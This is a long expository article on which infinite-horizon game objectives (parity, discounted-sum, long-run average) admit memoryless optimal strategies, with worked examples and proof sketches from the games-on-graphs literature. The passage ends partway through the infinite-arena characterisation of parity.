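# Which infinite-horizon objectives can be met without memory, and what this means for the rewards of learned agents

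## What does it mean to judge an endless run, and what is a memoryless strategy?

Games on graphs are a mathematical model of systems that never stop acting. A lift controller, a web server or a robot that patrols a building makes no final move after which its score could be added up, so its behaviour has to be judged as an infinite sequence of events. The model comes from automata theory and logic, and computer scientists later took it up for checking programs and for synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. A recurring question in the field is how much of its past such a system has to remember in order to do as well as possible. For some goals, a controller that reacts only to where it is now does as well as any other, while for other goals every such controller fails.

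### Arenas, colours and runs

The game takes place on a directed graph, the arena. Each vertex belongs either to the agent, for whom a designer seeks a strategy, or to the opponent, who stands for whatever the designer does not control. A token starts on some vertex, and the owner of that vertex pushes it along one of the outgoing edges to the next. Every vertex has at least one way out, so this goes on for ever, and both players see all of it. (Many papers call the agent Eve and the opponent Adam.)

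Each edge carries a colour, which is a label for whatever matters about that step, such as "docked", "fell down the stairs", or a number such as a reward. Some papers colour the vertices instead, which changes a few later results. An infinite path through the arena, called a play or a run, produces an infinite sequence of colours, and we judge the run by that sequence alone. An objective is the set of colour sequences that count as success for the agent. The opponent succeeds exactly when the agent fails. A payoff function assigns each colour sequence a number, which the agent tries to make large and the opponent tries to make small.

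Objectives and payoff functions are defined without reference to any particular arena. For example, "return to the dock again and again" is the same objective in a two-room flat and in a hospital. The central definition below depends on this.

The table lists the standard objectives and payoffs as defined in *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) and illustrates them with a patrol robot. The last column shows which are prefix-independent, meaning that changing a finite beginning of the run does not affect the result.

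| Name | Success, or payoff | For the robot | Prefix-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | a bad colour never occurs | it never drives onto the stairs | no |
| Reachability | a good colour occurs at least once | it gets to the dock | no |
| Büchi | a given colour occurs infinitely often | it keeps coming back to the dock | yes |
| Co-Büchi | a given colour occurs only finitely often | it bumps into furniture for a while, then never again | yes |
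| Parity | the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even | alarms and repairs, explained below | yes |
| Discounted sum | r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, with 0 < λ < 1 | a room cleaned today counts for more than one cleaned tomorrow | no |
| Long-run average | the limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n | the share of its time that it spends on patrol | yes |

In a parity objective, the colours are whole numbers called priorities, and a run succeeds exactly when the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose the robot's ordinary steps have priority 1, docking has 2, a fault alarm has 3 and a completed repair has 4. If alarms keep occurring for ever, the robot succeeds only if repairs do too. If alarms and repairs both stop, it succeeds only if it keeps docking. A run that ends in 3 6 3 6 3 6 … succeeds whatever came before, and one that ends in 3 3 3 … fails. Büchi is the special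 case with priorities 1 and 2, and co-Büchi the case with 2 and 3. Parity matters beyond such examples because deterministic automata with a parity condition can recognise every omega-regular objective, meaning every objective that a finite automaton reading infinite words can recognise.

The discounted sum gives more weight to earlier rewards. With λ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 gives a discounted sum of 10, and about 65 per cent of that comes from the first ten steps. The long-run average doesn't depend on those ten steps, or even on the first ten million, but the limit that defines it may not exist. If the robot patrols for 1 hour, rests for 2, patrols for 4, rests for 8, and so on, its average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. The payoff is then usually defined as the lower of the two limiting values (the limit inferior). Bertrand and colleagues also define a version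 with the upper one and note that in most settings the choice makes no difference.

A payoff function turns into an objective as soon as someone sets a threshold, for example "a long-run average of at least one half".

### How much a strategy remembers

A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next edge for every possible finite history, and it may use the whole history. A positional strategy, also called memoryless, uses only the current vertex, so one can write it as a table with one edge for each of the agent's vertices. A finite-memory strategy can also use a limited amount of information about the history. It consists of a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule that updates the memory after every step, and a table that gives the next edge for each pair of vertex and memory state. A positional strategy is a finite-memory strategy with a single memory state.

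The smallest arena that separates these classes has one vertex, which belongs to the agent, and two loops on it, one coloured a and one coloured b. There are exactly two positional strategies here, "always a" and "always b". Take the objective "see a infinitely often". Always taking a achieves it, and no memory is necessary. Now take "see both a and b infinitely often". Always taking a never produces b, and always taking b never produces a, so both positional strategies fail. Yet the agent can obviously succeed, by alternating. One bit does it: the memory holds the colour of the last loop, the agent takes the other one, and the run is abababab…. (Tossing a coin at every step would also work, with probability 1, but a positional strategy is deterministic by definition.)

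The same thing happens when there is an opponent. In *Infinite Games*, Mazala (2002) describes an arena of seven vertices in which the agent now and then reaches a fork. The agent loses if it always turns the same way from some point on, but wins if it alternates, however long the opponent makes it wait between visits. It has to remember which way it turned last time but not how long ago that was, so one bit is again enough.

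A slightly more demanding objective on the two loops can't be met with any finite memory. Let a give reward 1 and b give reward 0, and require that b occurs infinitely often and that the long-run average reward is 1. With k memory states and no opponent, the run must eventually repeat a cycle of at most k steps. If b occurs infinitely often, it occurs at least once in that cycle, so the average is at most 1 − 1/k. A strategy that takes b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets the objective, because the b's become so rare that they don't lower the long-run average. But it has to count ever longer stretches, which no finite automaton can do.

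### Winning, and playing optimally

A strategy wins from a vertex if every run that starts there and follows the strategy succeeds, whatever the opponent does. The agent's winning region is the set of vertices from which it has a winning strategy, and a strategy is optimal if it wins from all of them. Bouyer, Casares and colleagues (2022) state in *Half-Positional Objectives Recognized by Deterministic Büchi Automata* that an optimal strategy need not win when it starts outside the winning region, even if the opponent later makes a mistake.

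For a payoff function f the counterpart of winning is the value of a vertex v, the best number that the agent can guarantee from there:

val(v) = sup_σ inf_τ f(run from v under σ and τ),

where σ ranges over the agent's strategies and τ over the opponent's. An optimal strategy guarantees the value from every vertex. Sometimes there is none. On the two loops, let the payoff be 1 − 1/n if the first b comes at step n, and 0 if b never comes. The value is 1, since waiting longer always pays more, but waiting for ever pays nothing. The agent can only get as close to 1 as it likes.

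A game is determined if one of the two players has a winning strategy (Martin 2018, *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games*). Rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, is not determined. For games where players take turns and see everything, Martin proved in 1975 that the game is determined whenever the objective is a Borel set, a very broad class that includes all the objectives in the table. We can't infer from determinacy how complicated the winner's strategy is.

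### Chance in place of the opponent

Often the robot must deal with a slippery floor rather than an adversary. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this case. At each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Bertrand and colleagues report the convention of counting chance as half a player, which makes an MDP a one-and-a-half-player game. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, where researchers say "state" for vertex and "policy" for strategy.

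When outcomes are random, a strategy can win surely, meaning in every possible run, or almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Suppose a jammed door opens with probability one half each time the robot pushes it. After n pushes the robot is still outside with probability 1/2ⁿ, so if it keeps pushing, it gets through almost surely. It does not get through surely, because there is a possible run in which the door never opens. For a payoff function, the agent maximises the expected payoff.

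The vertex with two loops is both an arena in which the opponent owns no vertices and an MDP with no random transitions. So deterministic memoryless policies can fail in MDPs too when the objective is to "see both a and b infinitely often".

### Positional means positional in every arena

So far "needs no memory" has described a strategy in one arena. The subject turns on a stronger notion, which describes the objective itself. In the wording of Casares and Ohlmann (2026), in *Positional ω-regular languages*, an objective is positional if, in every game with that objective, the agent can play optimally using positional strategies. If the same holds for the opponent as well, the objective is bipositional. (The terms vary a good deal. Bouyer and colleagues say "half-positional" where Casares and Ohlmann say "positional", and Bertrand and colleagues reserve "positional" for the case where both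 players can do without memory.)

Positionality is a claim about every arena, so a single arena where memory is needed refutes it. For "see both a and b infinitely often", the two loops are such an arena. This holds even though memory is useless in many other arenas, such as a ring with one a-edge and one b-edge, where the token passes both colours whatever anyone does. A proof of positionality has to cover all arenas, including those in which an opponent does its best to keep the token away from a. The success of "always a" on the two loops therefore proves almost nothing about whether "see a infinitely often" is positional.

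"Every arena" may mean all finite arenas, all arenas including infinite ones, or only those in which the agent owns every vertex. An objective can be positional over one of these classes without being positional over a larger one, so a theorem about positionality establishes it only for the class the theorem names.

For a fixed arena, Kupferman and Shenwald study how hard it is to decide who wins a positional-player game, in which one or both players may use only memoryless strategies. This is a sensible question for an engineer whose hardware has no room for memory. But an agent that loses such a game may still be able to win with one bit of memory, which never happens when the objective is positional.

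### One strategy for all starting points

To be optimal, a single positional strategy must win from every vertex in the winning region, that is, every starting vertex from which the agent can win. The literature calls this requirement uniformity.

Casares and Ohlmann illustrate the difference with the objective "the run starts with ab". Here is one arena that exhibits it. There are two vertices, both the agent's, and from each of them an a-edge and a b-edge lead to the other. If the token starts on the left, the agent wins by taking a on the left and b on the right. If it starts on the right, the agent wins with the opposite table. Each starting point has its positional winning strategy, but no single table covers both, because it would have to prescribe a at both vertices, and then the run is aaaa…. (The two loops on a single vertex refute this objective more bluntly, since it defeats both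 positional strategies there from the only starting point there is.)

We require uniformity, meaning that the robot uses the same table wherever it starts, because a robot that chose its table according to the room where it was switched on would have to remember that room.

For prefix-independent objectives the distinction disappears, although merging the separate strategies takes a little care. An arena that Mazala presents as a parity game can be pictured as four rooms in a row with a dock at each end. From either middle room, the robot can win by going through the other middle room to the dock beyond it. Both plans work, but a strategy that combines only their first moves sends the robot right from the left middle room and left from the right one, so it moves between them forever and never docks.

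Ranking the starting vertices fixes this. At each vertex, the agent uses the plan of the lowest-ranked start whose plan can reach that vertex. Following a plan keeps the token among vertices that the plan can reach, so the rank of the plan in use never rises. It cannot fall forever, so the agent eventually settles on one winning plan. If the objective is prefix-independent, the moves before that point do not affect whether the run meets it. In the four rooms, suppose the left middle room is ranked first. Its plan also passes through the right middle room, so the robot now goes right from both.

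### What simplicity buys

A finite arena has only finitely many positional strategies. If it has ten vertices with two edges out of each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positional strategies, but uncountably many that use the history. Fixing a positional strategy removes all the agent's choices, so checking it means checking whether every infinite path in the remaining graph is a success. In principle, one could check every positional strategy, though this is impractical in a large arena. Better methods also benefit from the list being finite. For a discounted sum in an MDP, Bertrand and colleagues describe a procedure called strategy improvement, which repeatedly replaces a positional policy with a strictly better one until it can't be improved. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many positional policies and none comes up twice.

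Positionality also lets us build a controller from a program that only checks whether the agent wins from a given vertex. To find a winning move at a vertex, we delete half of the edges that leave it and run the program again. If the agent still wins, a good edge is among those left, and if not, it is among those deleted. A few rounds of halving find a winning move. This works because one fixed edge at that vertex is enough; if the agent had to alternate between two edges, there may be no single edge that wins. The result is a table with one entry per vertex, which is about as small and as easy to inspect as a controller can get.

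## Why do discounted, average-reward and parity games need no memory?

On a finite arena, the agent and the opponent each need only a table with one edge per vertex to play optimally for the discounted sum, the long-run average and parity, three of the most common criteria. The classical proof for discounted sums uses an equation for the values, the one for averages splits runs into cycles, and the one for parity divides the arena region by region.

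### A loop and a cycle

In a simple example, the agent controls a vertex v with two outgoing edges. One is a loop with reward 3. The other has reward 0 and leads to a vertex w, whose only edge completes a cycle back to v with reward 8. The agent chooses between the two edges each time the token is on v, but it has only two positional strategies, "always loop" and "always cycle".

The cycle has the better long-run average, 4 against 3. Under discounting, the delay before the 8 matters. Write γ for the discount factor (the λ of the earlier table), as is usual in reinforcement learning. The discounted sums from v are

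always loop: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

always cycle: 8γ + 8γ³ + 8γ⁵ + … = 8γ/(1 − γ²)

and the second is larger exactly when 8γ > 3(1 + γ), that is, when γ > 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the loop gives 6 and the cycle about 5.3. At γ = 0.9 they give 30 and about 37.9.

An agent with memory could mix the two but would gain nothing by it. The rewards 0, 8, 3, repeated forever, average 11/3, which is less than 4. At γ = 0.9 their discounted sum is about 35.5, which also lies between the values of the two choices on their own. A proof must show that no other mixture does better, and that this remains true in larger arenas with an opponent.

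### Discounted sums: an equation for the values

Lloyd Shapley introduced discounted games in 1953 and proved that they need no memory, as Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, recount. His method starts from the remark that a discounted sum is the first reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest. If x(v) is the value of v, we therefore expect that

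x(v) = max [r + γx(u)] if v belongs to the agent,

x(v) = min [r + γx(u)] if v belongs to the opponent,

where the maximum or minimum runs over all edges out of v, u is the vertex at the end of the edge and r is its reward. This gives one equation per vertex, with the unknowns on both sides.

To solve the system, read the right-hand side as an update T, which turns any guess x into a new guess Tx. Suppose two guesses x and y differ by at most d at every vertex. Then r + γx(u) and r + γy(u) differ by at most γd, and the largest or smallest entry of a list can't move further than the entries themselves do. So

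max |Tx(v) − Ty(v)| ≤ γ · max |x(v) − y(v)|,

with both maxima over all vertices. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction with factor γ. There can't be two solutions, because an update would leave both where they are and yet bring them closer together. And there is one, because when we update again and again, the change from each round to the next shrinks at least by the factor γ, so the guesses converge.

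In the example with γ = 0.9, starting from a guess of 0 at both vertices, the first round gives 3 at v and 8 at w, the second gives 7.2 and 10.7, and the third gives 9.63 and 14.48. The loop looks better in the first round because the guess for w is still 0, but the cycle looks better from the second round on. The values converge to about 37.9 at v and 42.1 at w, and after a hundred rounds the error is at most about a thousandth.

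A positional strategy can now be read off the solution x. At each of its vertices, the agent takes an edge that attains the maximum. Suppose it does so while the opponent plays in any way at all, with as much memory as it likes. Then at every step t of the run

x(vₜ) ≤ rₜ + γx(vₜ₊₁).

At the agent's vertices the two sides are equal, and at the opponent's the left side is the minimum over all edges, so whichever edge the opponent takes can't give less. Substituting each inequality into the one before gives

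x(v₀) ≤ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿx(vₙ).

The last term tends to 0, so the agent gets at least x(v₀). If the opponent always takes an edge that attains the minimum, the same calculation with the inequalities reversed shows that the agent gets at most x(v₀). So x is the value, and both positional strategies are optimal from every starting vertex.

The proof also covers more general games. Gimbert and Kelmendi's definition lets the discount factor vary from state to state, in which case the largest factor replaces γ. Random transitions only replace x(u) with an expected value, so the map is still a contraction.

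### Long-run averages: cutting a run into cycles

When γ = 1, the update is no longer a contraction, so average-reward games need a different proof. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski gave one in 1979 by comparing the infinite game with a finite one. The version below comes from *Games on Graphs*, which Nathanaël Fijalkow coordinated.

In the finite game, the players move the token until it returns to a vertex it has already visited. The payoff is the average reward on the cycle this completes. With n vertices, the game ends within n steps, so we can find its value by working backwards from all possible endings. Let x be the value of this first-cycle game from a given starting vertex.

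The infinite game has the same value. To guarantee x there, the agent keeps a record of the vertices visited and deletes each cycle from it as soon as the cycle closes. The record is then always a path without repetitions that could have arisen in the finite game, so the agent can use it to keep playing its optimal strategy for that game. Every cycle it deletes therefore has an average of at least x. At any time, at most n − 1 of the steps taken so far lie outside the deleted cycles, which is too few to affect the long-run average, so that average is also at least x. The opponent can hold it to at most x in the same way. In the run with rewards 0, 8, 3, …, for instance, the deleted cycles have averages 4 and 3 in turn, and the first is twice as long, so the overall average is (2·4 + 3)/3 = 11/3.

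This strategy still uses the record as memory. To remove it, we can take one of the agent's vertices, v, with several outgoing edges, and change the finite game slightly: when the token first reaches v, we wipe the record and look for cycles only from then on. The comparison with the infinite game still holds, because one wipe affects only a finite beginning, which doesn't change the long-run average, so the value stays the same. The agent now moves from v at most once, since the next visit to v closes a cycle and ends the game. It makes that move with an empty record, so where the token started and how it reached v don't matter. The agent therefore needs only one edge out of v, the same one for every starting vertex.

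Deleting the other edges at v changes no values, so we can do the same at the agent's remaining vertices, one at a time. When each of the agent's vertices has a single edge left, those edges form an optimal positional strategy. The same procedure works for the opponent.

Finiteness matters here because it bounds the number of steps left over in the record. When both players use positional strategies, the run ends by repeating one simple cycle, so its average has a limit. The proof therefore also shows that, with whole-number rewards, the value is a fraction whose denominator is at most n.

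### Long-run averages as a limit, and Blackwell optimality

A second proof derives the average-reward case from the discounted case. It multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a steady reward of 1 has the value 1. In the example, "always loop" then has the value 3 and "always cycle" the value 8γ/(1 + γ), which tends to 4 as γ tends to 1. More generally, a pair of positional strategies produces a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever, and the scaled sum tends to the average reward on that cycle.

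For each γ, Shapley's theorem provides an optimal pair of positional strategies. There are only finitely many pairs, and the discounted sum of each is a quotient of two polynomials in γ. Two such quotients either agree everywhere or cross at finitely many points. Beyond the last crossing, at some γ₀ < 1, the order of the pairs never changes, so a pair that is optimal for one γ above γ₀ is optimal for all of them. As γ tends to 1, the inequalities that express this optimality become inequalities between averages, so neither player can do better with another positional strategy. Memory doesn't help either, because any run against a fixed positional strategy splits into simple cycles as before, and the other player could do at least as well by going round the best of them for ever.

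Fijalkow and colleagues work out a game with five vertices in which the optimal strategies change when γ passes about 0.293, then 0.5, then about 0.841. After that they stay the same, and they are also optimal for the average, whose value is 5/3. According to Gimbert and Kelmendi, Derman used this route through discounting for MDPs in 1962, while Gillette's 1957 proof for two players was wrong and Liggett and Lippman corrected it in 1969.

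Unlike the cycle argument, the limit argument shows that every finite MDP has a single positional policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell. In the example, "always cycle" is Blackwell optimal, since it is optimal for every γ above 0.6. The argument also works with random transitions, because the expected discounted sum of each positional policy is still a quotient of polynomials.

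A Blackwell optimal policy also maximises the long-run average, but the converse is false. For example, if we add a starting vertex with two edges to v, with rewards 0 and 100, the average is the same whichever edge the agent takes first. A Blackwell optimal policy has to take the edge with reward 100, since it is better for every γ.

The rewards determine how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. If we lower the 8 in the example to 6.1, the cycle still has the better average, 3.05 against 3, but its discounted sum is larger only when γ exceeds 3/3.1, or about 0.968. The threshold approaches 1 as that reward falls towards 6. So no single discount factor below 1 gives the average-optimal policy in every arena.

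For a given arena, however, any γ close enough to 1 is safe. Fijalkow and colleagues show that with n vertices and rewards between −W and W, the scaled discounted value differs from the average value by at most 2nW(1 − γ). If the rewards are whole numbers, different candidates for the average value are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so when γ is above 1 − 1/(4n²(n − 1)W), rounding the scaled discounted value to the nearest candidate gives the average value. For ten vertices and rewards between −10 and 10, this threshold is 1 − 1/36,000. The threshold covers the worst case, and for many arenas a much lower γ is enough.

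### Parity: taking the arena apart

The proof for parity games relies on attractors. The agent's attractor to a set S of vertices is the set of vertices from which the agent can force the token into S. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) defines it in stages, starting with S. Each stage adds every agent vertex that has at least one edge into the current set, and every opponent vertex whose edges all lead into it. The process stops when there are no more vertices to add.

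Inside the attractor, the agent always moves to a vertex from an earlier stage. The opponent can't avoid doing the same, so the token reaches S after finitely many steps. This strategy is positional, and *Improvement in Small Progress Measures* (2015) notes that computing it takes time proportional to the number of vertices and edges. No agent vertex outside the attractor has an edge into it, and every opponent vertex outside has an edge that avoids it. So if we remove the attractor, every remaining vertex still has an outgoing edge, and what remains is again an arena. The agent cannot leave this smaller arena, though the opponent may be able to. The roles are reversed for the opponent's attractors.

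For convenience, we put the priorities on vertices. We can convert any game with priorities on edges into an equivalent one of this form by inserting a vertex with a single exit in the middle of each edge, giving it that edge's priority, and giving the original vertices priority 0.

Induction on the number of priorities shows that every vertex belongs to one player's winning region, and that each player has a single positional strategy that wins from every vertex in their region. If there is only one priority, the same player wins every play, whatever the moves. Otherwise, let d be the largest priority and suppose it is even (if it is odd, swap the players). Let A be the agent's attractor to the vertices of priority d. Removing A leaves an arena with fewer priorities, so both statements hold there by induction.

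Suppose first that the agent wins everywhere in the rest of the arena. Then it also wins everywhere in the full arena. In A it heads for a vertex of priority d and takes any edge from there, and outside A it uses the strategy that the induction provides. If the token enters A infinitely often, it visits priority d infinitely often. Since d is the largest priority and is even, the agent wins. Otherwise the token eventually stays outside A, where the agent follows a winning strategy, and the agent wins because parity is prefix-independent.

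Now suppose that the opponent wins from some set U in the rest. The agent cannot leave U, because it has no edge from U into A, and if it had an edge from a vertex in U to one where it wins, it would win from that vertex too. So the opponent wins from U in the full arena, and also from its own attractor B to U, by first forcing the token into U. We then remove B and repeat the argument on what is left. Each round removes at least one vertex, so the process eventually stops. The agent then wins from whatever remains, because the opponent has no edge from there into any removed region. At each removed vertex, the opponent uses its strategy from the round that removed it. The agent can leave a removed region only for one removed earlier, which can happen only finitely often.

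Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to its dock, which has priority 2, while all other places have priority 1. From the dock it can go to a side room, which leads only back to the dock, or into a corridor. In the corridor, the opponent decides whether the robot returns to the dock or goes to a cellar with no exit. The robot's attractor to the dock contains the dock and the side room, but not the corridor, because the opponent need not send the robot back. Only priority 1 occurs in the corridor and the cellar, so the opponent wins there. The opponent's attractor to these two places contains nothing else, since the robot can choose the side room. Removing them leaves the dock and the side room, and the robot wins from both. The entry for the dock in the robot's table is "side room".

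The proof also gives an algorithm, usually credited to McNaughton and Zielonka. Fijalkow and colleagues bound its running time by order m·nᵈ⁻¹ for m edges, n vertices and d priorities, so it can be slow when there are many priorities.

The result for average-reward games also implies that parity games on finite arenas need no memory. Fijalkow and colleagues replace each priority p by the reward (−n)ᵖ, where n is the number of positions in the arena. A simple cycle has at most n steps, so the reward for its largest priority outweighs the rewards for all smaller priorities together. The average is therefore positive if the largest priority is even and negative if it is odd. A positional strategy that guarantees an average of at least 0 allows only cycles whose largest priority is even, so it wins the parity game. Because the rewards depend on n, this translates one arena at a time and doesn't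 make parity itself an average-reward objective.

### What the proofs share

Suppose the agent has two ways of returning to a vertex and can interleave them freely. In an average-reward game, joining the two cycles end to end gives an average between their separate averages. In a parity game, the largest priority on the joined cycle is the larger of the two cycles' largest priorities, so if both are odd, the result is odd.

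Discounted sums behave in the same way, though this is less obvious. If a return takes k steps and is worth V when the agent repeats it for ever, then taking it once and continuing from v with a value of y is worth

(1 − γᵏ)V + γᵏy,

which is a weighted average of V and y. So no sequence of returns is worth more than the better of the two repeated for ever. In all three cases, interleaving does not beat the better return. Nor does it fall below the worse one, which is why the opponent needs no memory either. Gimbert and Kelmendi's "submixing" condition states the agent's half of this idea for whole infinite runs.

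"See both a and b infinitely often" lacks this property, since either loop alone fails but the two together succeed. *First Cycle Games* (Aminof and Rubin, 2014) gives a subtler example that has misled researchers. The game ends when the first cycle closes, and the agent wins if that cycle has even length. The opponent sends the token to the agent in one or two steps, and the agent sends it back in one or two. To make the total even, the agent has to copy the opponent's choice, which requires remembering it.

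This small game is a counterexample to a 2004 claim by Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov that positional strategies suffice in first-cycle games whenever the result doesn't depend on where on the cycle one starts counting. Aminof and Rubin repair the claim by also requiring that joining two winning cycles end to end gives a winning cycle, and that joining two losing cycles gives a losing one. Parity meets this requirement, and so does an average above a given threshold. Even length doesn't, because joining two losing cycles of odd length gives a winning cycle of even length.

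## Which objectives let both players do without memory?

In discounted, average-reward and parity games, a player who switches between two ways of returning to a vertex does no better than by always using the better one. Gimbert and Zielonka (2005), in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, proved that both players can play optimally without memory on all finite arenas (bipositionality) exactly when the objective has a general form of this property and a second property about the past. Far fewer objectives are bipositional on infinite arenas. On both kinds of arena, bipositionality also depends on whether the colours are on edges or vertices.

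### Monotone and selective preferences

The theorem is about preferences, so it covers both objectives and payoff functions. The notation x ⊑ y means that the infinite colour sequence y is at least as good for the agent as x, and x ⊏ y means that y is strictly better. Any two sequences must be comparable, and the relation must be transitive. A payoff function f gives such a preference, with x ⊑ y whenever f(x) ≤ f(y), and an objective gives one with only two levels, success and failure. The opponent has the reverse preference.

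At a vertex, a player usually chooses between sets of possible futures, so we need to compare sets too. For sets X and Y of infinite sequences, X ⊑ Y means that for every x in X some y in Y is at least as good, and X ⊏ Y means that some y in Y is strictly better than every x in X. Gimbert and Zielonka describe these sets using regular languages, sets of finite words that a finite automaton can recognise. For such a language M, let [M] be the set of infinite sequences whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some word in M. If M consists of a, aa, aaa and so on, then [M] contains only aaa….

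A preference is monotone if, for all regular languages M and N,

[xM] ⊏ [xN] for some finite word x implies [yM] ⊑ [yN] for every finite word y.

So if N is better than M after one past, M is never strictly better than N after another. The past may still change how good each option is, and may even make them equal.

A preference is selective if, for every finite word x and all regular languages M, N and K,

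[x(M ∪ N)\*K] ⊑ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK],

where the star stands for any number of words from the language, one after another. We can picture a vertex with two kinds of round trip, M and N, and an exit K. The left side contains everything the agent can do by mixing the two kinds of trip and perhaps leaving at some point. The right side contains only the pure plans, which are to make M-trips for ever, to make N-trips for ever, or to leave at once. In a selective preference, mixing never gives anything better than the best pure plan.

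Both players have optimal positional strategies in every finite arena if and only if ⊑ and its reverse are both monotone and selective.

### Testing three payoffs

The long-run average is monotone and selective, both for the preference and for its reverse. It is monotone because it doesn't depend on any finite past. To show that it is selective, we can draw the automata for M, N and K as one graph, joined at a single vertex t. By the cycle-cutting argument above, no run on a finite graph has a higher average than the best simple cycle. A simple cycle goes through t at most once, so it lies entirely in the part for M, N or K, and the agent can repeat it forever without mixing. The same argument with the worst cycle proves selectivity for the reverse preference.

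"See both a and b infinitely often" is also monotone, again because the past doesn't matter, but it isn't selective. Let M contain only the word a, N only the word b, and K only the empty word, and let x be the empty word. Mixing gives abab…, which succeeds, while the pure plans give aaa… and bbb…, which both fail. This is the same example as the arena with two loops. The reverse preference is both monotone and selective, so the opponent needs no memory for this objective, although the agent does.

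Gimbert and Zielonka also give a payoff that is selective without being monotone, the highest running average that the run ever reaches:

f(r₁r₂r₃…) = sup over n of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

Suppose the agent must choose between the futures 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …. If the past was 0, 0, 0, 0, the running average peaks at 2/5 with the first future and approaches 1 with the second, so the second is better. If the past was 1, 1, 1, 1, the first future gives a peak of 6/5 and the second only 1. An agent that can reach the same vertex after either past must therefore remember which one occurred.

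### Why the two properties are enough

The conditions are necessary because each violation gives an arena where the agent owns every vertex and needs memory to play optimally. If ⊑ is not monotone, the words x and y lead from two starting vertices to the same vertex t, where the agent chooses between M and N, and the best choice depends on the starting vertex. If ⊑ is not selective, x leads to a vertex with M-trips, N-trips and the exit K, and the agent gains by mixing M-trips and N-trips.

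For the converse, Gimbert and Zielonka use induction on the number of edges minus the number of vertices. They choose a vertex t where the agent has several exits and divide those exits into two groups. Keeping only the first group gives an arena G₀, and keeping only the second gives G₁. Both arenas have fewer edges than the original and the same vertices, so by induction both players have optimal positional strategies in each. By monotonicity, one of the arenas, say G₀, is at least as good for the agent from t as the other when the opponent plays optimally in each, whatever happened before t.

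The agent's optimal strategy for G₀ is then also optimal in the full arena. Let the opponent use one bit of memory to record which group the agent's last exit from t belonged to, and play its optimal strategy for the corresponding smaller arena. Whatever the agent does, the run after the first visit to t consists of stretches from G₀ and stretches from G₁. By selectivity, mixing them is no better for the agent than staying in one of them, and by monotonicity G₁ is no better than G₀. So the agent gains nothing from the exits we removed.

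The proof uses the opponent's bit only to show that the agent's strategy is optimal. Repeating the induction with the roles swapped gives the opponent an optimal positional strategy too. Any optimal strategy for one player forms an optimal pair with any optimal strategy for the other.

### From one player to two

The proof of necessity uses only arenas where one player owns every vertex. It follows that if each player has optimal positional strategies in every finite arena where that player owns all the vertices, then ⊑ and its reverse are monotone and selective, so both players have optimal positional strategies in all finite arenas, including those where they play against each other. Gimbert and Zielonka consider this result much more useful in practice than the theorem itself.

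For the long-run average, this result makes most of the previous section's argument unnecessary. An agent on its own goes to the simple cycle with the highest average reward it can reach and stays there, and an opponent on its own does the same with the lowest. Both plans are positional, so by this result average-reward games are bipositional on finite arenas.

The test must be applied to both players. For "see both a and b infinitely often", the opponent passes on arenas where only it moves, but the agent fails on the two loops. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) points out that the approach does not fully carry over from positional to finite-memory strategies.

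Gimbert and Zielonka use the lift to find a new payoff that has both parity and the long-run average as special cases. Each colour is a pair of a priority and a reward. The payoff is the long-run average of the rewards, taken only over the steps with the highest priority that occurs infinitely often. If a run repeats (1, 9), (2, 4), (1, 9), (2, 6) forever, that priority is 2, so the payoff is the average of 4 and 6, which is 5. With a single priority, this is the ordinary long-run average. If even priorities always carry reward 1 and odd ones reward 0, the payoff is 1 when the parity objective is met and 0 when it is not. A player alone on a finite arena again does best by repeating the best simple cycle, so by the lift the payoff is bipositional.

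Other ways of combining the two criteria don't preserve this property. An earlier example combined a Büchi objective (b must occur infinitely often) with a threshold on the average (it must be 1), and this needs infinite memory even on two loops.

### Average reward fails on infinite arenas

The arguments for averages rely on there being a best simple cycle, and an infinite arena may not have one. Let the agent own a single vertex with infinitely many loops, whose rewards are −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. If it takes each loop once, in this order, its average after n steps is

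−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n,

which tends to 0, because the sum in the numerator grows only like the logarithm of n. But a positional strategy repeats one loop for ever and gets −1/n for some fixed n. The value is 0, the agent can attain it, and no positional strategy does. Finite memory doesn't help either, since the run then keeps repeating a finite set of loops and its average stays below 0.

The example still works with just two rewards instead of infinitely many. A round trip of n steps, one with reward −1 and the others with reward 0, can replace the nth loop. Its average is again −1/n, and taking longer and longer trips again brings the overall average to 0.

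An agent may need memory even when every vertex has at most two exits. Suppose an agent walks along an infinite path where every step has reward −1. After any number n of steps, it can turn off onto a detour of n² steps, each with reward 0, that leads back to the start. A positional strategy either stays on the path forever, with average −1, or always turns off at the same place, with average −1/(n + 1). An agent with memory can turn off later each time and get an average of 0.

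### On all arenas, only parity remains

Colcombet and Niwiński (2006), in *On the positional determinacy of edge–labeled games*, showed that the only prefix-independent objectives that are bipositional on all edge-coloured arenas, finite and infinite, are parity objectives with finitely many priorities, once each colour is given a suitable priority. This holds even if the set of colours is infinite.

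*Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) adapts the proof from coloured edges to coloured vertices. Its steps are given here with coloured edges, which make them easier to follow. For a prefix-independent bipositional objective, a finite word u is called good if the run uuu… meets the objective and bad otherwise. If uv is good, so is vu, because the runs uvuv… and vuvu… differ only by the initial u.

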